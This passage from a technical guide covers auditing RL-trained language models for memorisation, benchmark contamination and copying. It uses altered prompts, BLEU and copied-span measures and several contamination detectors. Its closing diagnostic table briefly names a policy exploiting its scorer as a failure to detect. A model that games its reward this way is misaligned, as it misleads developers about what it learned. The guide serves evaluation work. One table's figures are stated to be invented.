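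*Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* (2026) ran a related test without any training. It gave a model examples of action sequences in its prompt, then reordered the middle steps so that the sequences no longer made sense as plans. The scrambled examples helped about as much as the originals, and the paper concludes that the model was using their surface form. If a run trained with shuffled references matched the original run on unseen prompts, that would support a similar conclusion about the references.

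### Alter the prompts

Unlike the item gap, altered prompts can show whether the policy is recalling answers or solving familiar problems more reliably. The developer changes a number in each training problem so that its answer changes, then records whether the policy gives the new answer, the old one or something else. Doing the same with unseen problems shows how much harder the alterations make the task. The figures below are invented.

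| Result | Training problems | Unseen problems |
|---|---|---|
| Solved in original form | 90% | 60% |
| Altered: gives the new answer | 62% | 58% |
| Altered: gives the old answer | 25% | 4% |
| Altered: gives another wrong answer | 13% | 38% |

When the problems are altered, the policy solves the training problems about as often as the unseen ones, so its 30-point advantage depended on the original problems. The third row suggests that recall is the main reason. A policy can also give an old answer without having memorised it, by overlooking a small change, but that happened on only 4% of the unseen problems. If the extra failures had been other wrong answers, the policy might instead have learned a procedure that works only for the original numbers.

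The alterations should also include some that leave the answer unchanged, such as new names or different wording. If these lower the score on training problems but not on unseen ones, the policy's recall probably depends on the exact wording. Chu and colleagues altered the rule behind every problem by changing the value of face cards, which tests a learned convention instead of a stored answer.

When open-ended text is altered, the old reference can help detect memorisation even if the new reference is unknown. In the altered thread where the landlord has agreed to the early move, a policy that still replies "bad idea, you'll lose the deposit" has missed the change. If it makes this mistake much more often on altered training threads than on altered held-out threads, it is probably reciting memorised replies.

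Passing the test does not prove that the policy solved the original problems by reasoning, since it may reproduce memorised answers only for prompts it saw in training. Altered prompts also don't reveal source artefacts, since the emojis can appear in answers to both the original and altered prompts.

### Measure copying

For long references, the developer can compare outputs directly with the training texts. Wang, Lau and colleagues do this with BLEU, comparing each output with the author's whole training corpus at once, so a four-word sequence counts as a match if it occurs in any of the author's passages. A high score on this test suggests copying, whereas it counts as success when BLEU is the reward.

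They interpret the average score, on a scale from 0 to 100, with four bands:

| BLEU against the author's corpus | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Below 20 | Low overlap |
| 20 to below 30 | Moderate overlap |
| 30 to below 40 | High overlap |
| 40 or more | Very high overlap, strong risk of memorisation |

Wang, Lau and colleagues warn that these bands fit their Gutenberg data and are not universal thresholds, because BLEU depends on output length, corpus size and how the references are constructed. A larger corpus, for example, gives each phrase more chances to match. In their own results, EDITORS scored 27.4 on the Gutenberg authors and 35.0 on ten bloggers, which moves it up a band, but the share of its text in copied spans of at least 25 characters was almost the same, at 0.74% and 0.75%.

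A developer can set a more suitable baseline by scoring the source's own held-out texts against the training texts. Our forum user repeats stock phrases, so even a perfect simulator would overlap with old posts. Overlap well above that of the user's held-out posts would be suspicious.

BLEU averages over many short matches, so the second measure is the longest common substring, which is the longest run of consecutive words that an output shares with any training passage. The keyword reward described earlier used the longest common subsequence, which allows gaps. The paper reports the average over all outputs and the worst case, and sets no bands for either. It also measures the longest copied span in characters, shown here with the other results for the task with summaries.

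| System | BLEU | Longest copied span, in characters | Attributed to the right author | Follows the summary, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with a prompt | 16.5 | 39 | 10.8% | 99.9 |
| StoryTrans | 5.0 | 25 | 13.4% | 0.7 |
| ASTRAPOP | 27.1 | 1,934 | 46.0% | 3.7 |
| Fine-tuning on the author's texts (StyleTunedLM) | 47.2 | 51 | 44.3% | 59.6 |
| EDITORS | 27.4 | 44 | 55.1% | 68.2 |

BLEU and the length of the longest copied span measure different kinds of overlap with the author's text, so neither can replace the other. ASTRAPOP and EDITORS have nearly the same BLEU score, but ASTRAPOP copied a span of 1,934 characters, or several hundred words. Its longest run of copied words averaged 161 over three trials with a standard deviation of 241, so one trial probably accounts for most of that average. An average can easily miss copying this rare. StyleTunedLM has a BLEU score in the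 top band but no copied span longer than 51 characters. It reused many short phrases, either the author's or common English ones, without reproducing whole passages.

The copying measures also showed a change that the style score did not detect. When the researchers first warmed up EDITORS on the authors' original passages, BLEU rose from 27.4 to 45.6 and the score for following the summary fell from 68.2 to 39.2, while attribution to the right author barely changed, at 54.1%. The researchers suggest that some of the warmed-up version's apparent style came from reproducing training passages.

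Both measures count shared words, so they miss paraphrased recall. If the policy has memorised "bad idea, you'll lose the deposit" and writes "don't do it, they'll keep your deposit", the longest common run is one word. A similarity judge would recognise the shared meaning but could not tell whether the policy had recalled the reply or predicted it correctly. The developer again needs to compare training threads with equally difficult unseen ones. If replies match the user's opinion on 90% of the training threads and 50% of the unseen ones, prediction alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

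### Look for contamination from earlier reinforcement learning

A developer knows which prompts were in their own training run, but they may have started from a model that someone else trained by reinforcement learning on undisclosed data. If that data included the test prompts, the baseline for the earlier tests is false. The partial-prompt test can find text that the model memorised during pretraining, while other detectors are designed to find traces of reinforcement learning itself.

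Most older detectors look for text that the model finds unusually probable. They suit pretraining and fine-tuning, which raise the probability of fixed texts, but reinforcement learning with an answer key provides no fixed text to check.

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training for Large Language Models*, look instead for a policy that has settled on one way of solving a problem. Their method, Self-Critique, asks the model for its most likely solution, then shows it that solution and asks for a different one. For each token in both solutions, it calculates the entropy,

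H = −Σ p(v) · log p(v), summed over the possible tokens v,

which is low when the model is nearly certain of the next token. This gives two sequences of entropies, E₁ and E₂, with lengths T₁ and T₂. The contamination score is

cos(E₁, E₂) · min(T₁, T₂) / max(T₁, T₂),

where cos is cosine similarity, computed after padding the shorter sequence with zeros. A high score means that the model followed much the same pattern even when asked to change its approach.

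Tao and colleagues tested the method on a benchmark they built, RL-MIA. They added half of the AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 problems to a large mathematics training set and kept the other half as clean examples. They also used two kinds of generated logic puzzle: knights and knaves, in which some characters always lie, and SAT, which asks whether a set of logical conditions can all hold. The table gives the AUC for telling contaminated problems from clean ones, where 0.5 is chance.

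| Test problems | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Knights and knaves | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| SAT | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Average | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Average for perplexity | 0.51 | 0.53 |

Each AIME figure compares 15 contaminated problems with 15 clean ones, so its margin of error is close to 0.2.

Self-Critique did worse when other researchers tested it. Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning*, trained the same two models on the same two kinds of puzzle, and Self-Critique's AUCs were between 0.43 and 0.54. Across eight models, Self-Critique averaged 0.51, while their own detector, Min-kNN Distance, averaged 0.70. Min-kNN Distance samples many solutions to a problem, counts the edits separating each solution from its nearest neighbour, and averages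 the smallest of these distances. Small distances suggest that the model was trained on the problem, because reinforcement learning makes its solutions more alike.

Solutions to unseen problems also grow more alike during training, but less so. After 200 training steps, Zhang and colleagues counted 4,673 recurring three-word fragments of symbolic reasoning on training problems and 3,476 on unseen ones. Four of their eight tests used released models and took the unseen problems from other collections, so the detector's scores there may partly reflect differences in collection or difficulty. The detector averaged 0.72 on those four models and 0.68 on the four trained on puzzles, where the seen and unseen problems were more alike.

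*LaRA* (Gwak, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) examines the model's internal activations instead of its outputs. It blanks out key information in a problem and in several similar ones, then measures at each layer how far the activations move, whether they move in the same direction as for the similar problems, and how much they vary when the blanked problem is reworded. It compares these measurements with those for problems known to be clean and averages the differences into one score.

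| Released model | LaRA | Self-Critique | Perplexity | LaRA's detection rate at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-2-7B-PRIME | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 19% |
| LIMR | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 46% |
| Olmo-3.1-7B-RL-Zero-Math | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 4% |

The first three columns of figures are AUCs. LaRA worked well on LIMR, but two simpler methods beat it on Eurus, and its result on Olmo was indistinguishable from chance. Each test compared 30 training problems with 30 from AIME 2026, so the source of the problems may again have influenced the result. The kind of alteration did not affect LaRA's detection much. On Eurus, AUCs were between 0.56 and 0.69 for versions that replaced numbers, inserted distractors or made other changes.

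Suppose 100 of 1,000 test prompts are contaminated. LaRA would flag 46 of them at its best detection rate and 4 at its worst. In both cases, it would also flag 45 clean prompts. These results may justify a closer look at a benchmark, but not the removal of individual prompts.

A developer who has the model from before reinforcement learning can better detect which prompts were used in training. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares the two versions on each prompt, measuring how much the success rate changed and how far the outputs shifted. The AUC was around 0.8 with labelled examples from the same kind of data. Detection was weaker on prompts that the earlier model already solved consistently, since training had little left to change.

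All these detectors estimate whether a prompt was in the training data, not whether the policy memorised its answer. A policy can learn a sound method from a prompt without memorising the answer, and then apply that method in much the same way every time. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) also notes that membership inference attacks do worse on models that generalise well.

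### Why a negative result does not clear a model

Later training can hide contamination while scores stay inflated. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on clean data and half the questions from six benchmarks, with solutions to those questions from a stronger model. They then ran GRPO on clean data only. The loss detector in the table flags responses to which the model gives unusually high probability. LiRA compares the model with a reference model and assumes the tester knows what kind of data was used in training.

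| Training | Average benchmark score | AUC, loss detector | AUC, LiRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean fine-tuning | 38.4% | n/a | n/a |
| Clean fine-tuning, then clean GRPO | 40.5% | n/a | n/a |
| Contaminated fine-tuning | 47.2% | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Contaminated fine-tuning, then clean GRPO | 45.6% | 0.61 | 0.80 |

After GRPO, the contaminated model still scored 5.0 points above the model trained through the same two stages on clean data. Wang, Li and colleagues put the remaining inflation at 7.1 points, but they compared the contaminated model with the clean model before GRPO. After 156 steps of GRPO, the loss detector and similar methods performed close to chance. LiRA performed better, but few outside auditors would have the information it needs.

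The inflated scores remained, so forgetting does not explain the change. Wang, Li and colleagues attribute it mainly to clipping, which limits how far one batch can move the policy. In their analysis, clipping weakens the influence of unusual correct solutions, which are more common on unseen questions. More typical solutions therefore have more influence on the updates, and the model's confidence on unseen questions catches up with its confidence on the contaminated ones. When they removed clipping from GRPO, the loss detector's AUC fell by 0.02 instead of 0.14. They stopped runs early if the model was about to collapse, so the runs with and without clipping may have had different amounts of training.

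Contamination introduced only during GRPO, however, did not raise the average score. After clean fine-tuning, a short GRPO run that included the benchmark questions gave an average of 39.7%, compared with 40.5% without them. Many more passes over the questions might change this, since correct guesses accumulate.

Contamination checks therefore work best before reinforcement learning starts, on the earliest available version of the model. After reinforcement learning, a positive result from a detector is a reason to investigate, but a negative result is only weak evidence against contamination. Results on test problems written after the model's training data ended are better evidence.

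### Decide what to change next

Several tests together can narrow down the cause. If more than one pattern applies, the developer should make one change at a time and repeat the audit after each, because changing either the scoring rule or the references alters both gaps.

| Pattern of results | Likely diagnosis | Next change |
|---|---|---|
| Large item gap, and old answers return on altered training prompts | Recall of individual references | Use fewer passes and more new prompts |
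| Large item gap, but altered training prompts keep most of the advantage and few old answers return | Greater reliability on familiar kinds of problem | Stop when held-out reward levels off, and add more varied prompts |
| Moderate average overlap with one very long copied span | Rare verbatim copying | Find the copied passage, then check for duplicates and warm-up data |
| Small item gap, large source gap, and outputs share the source's habits | Source artefacts | Add sources, or use the same source's other references as negatives; if the aim is imitation, the habits may be wanted |
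| Similarity to right and mismatched references rises equally, on every source | Generic text | Add contrastive negatives |
| Reward rises on every source, but human ratings stay flat or fall | Exploitation of the scorer | Read the highest-scoring outputs and change the scoring rule |
| A shuffled-reference run improves true performance on unseen prompts as much as the original run | Training brought out existing abilities, format or stored answers | Test on new problems and try better prompts before collecting more references |
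| Scores rise on an old benchmark but not on newer problems of similar difficulty | Possible contamination of the benchmark | Replace the benchmark and check the starting model |
| Gains hold on new prompts, altered prompts and several other sources, and independent ratings rise | The policy probably learned the skill | Repeat with another random seed and more distant sources |
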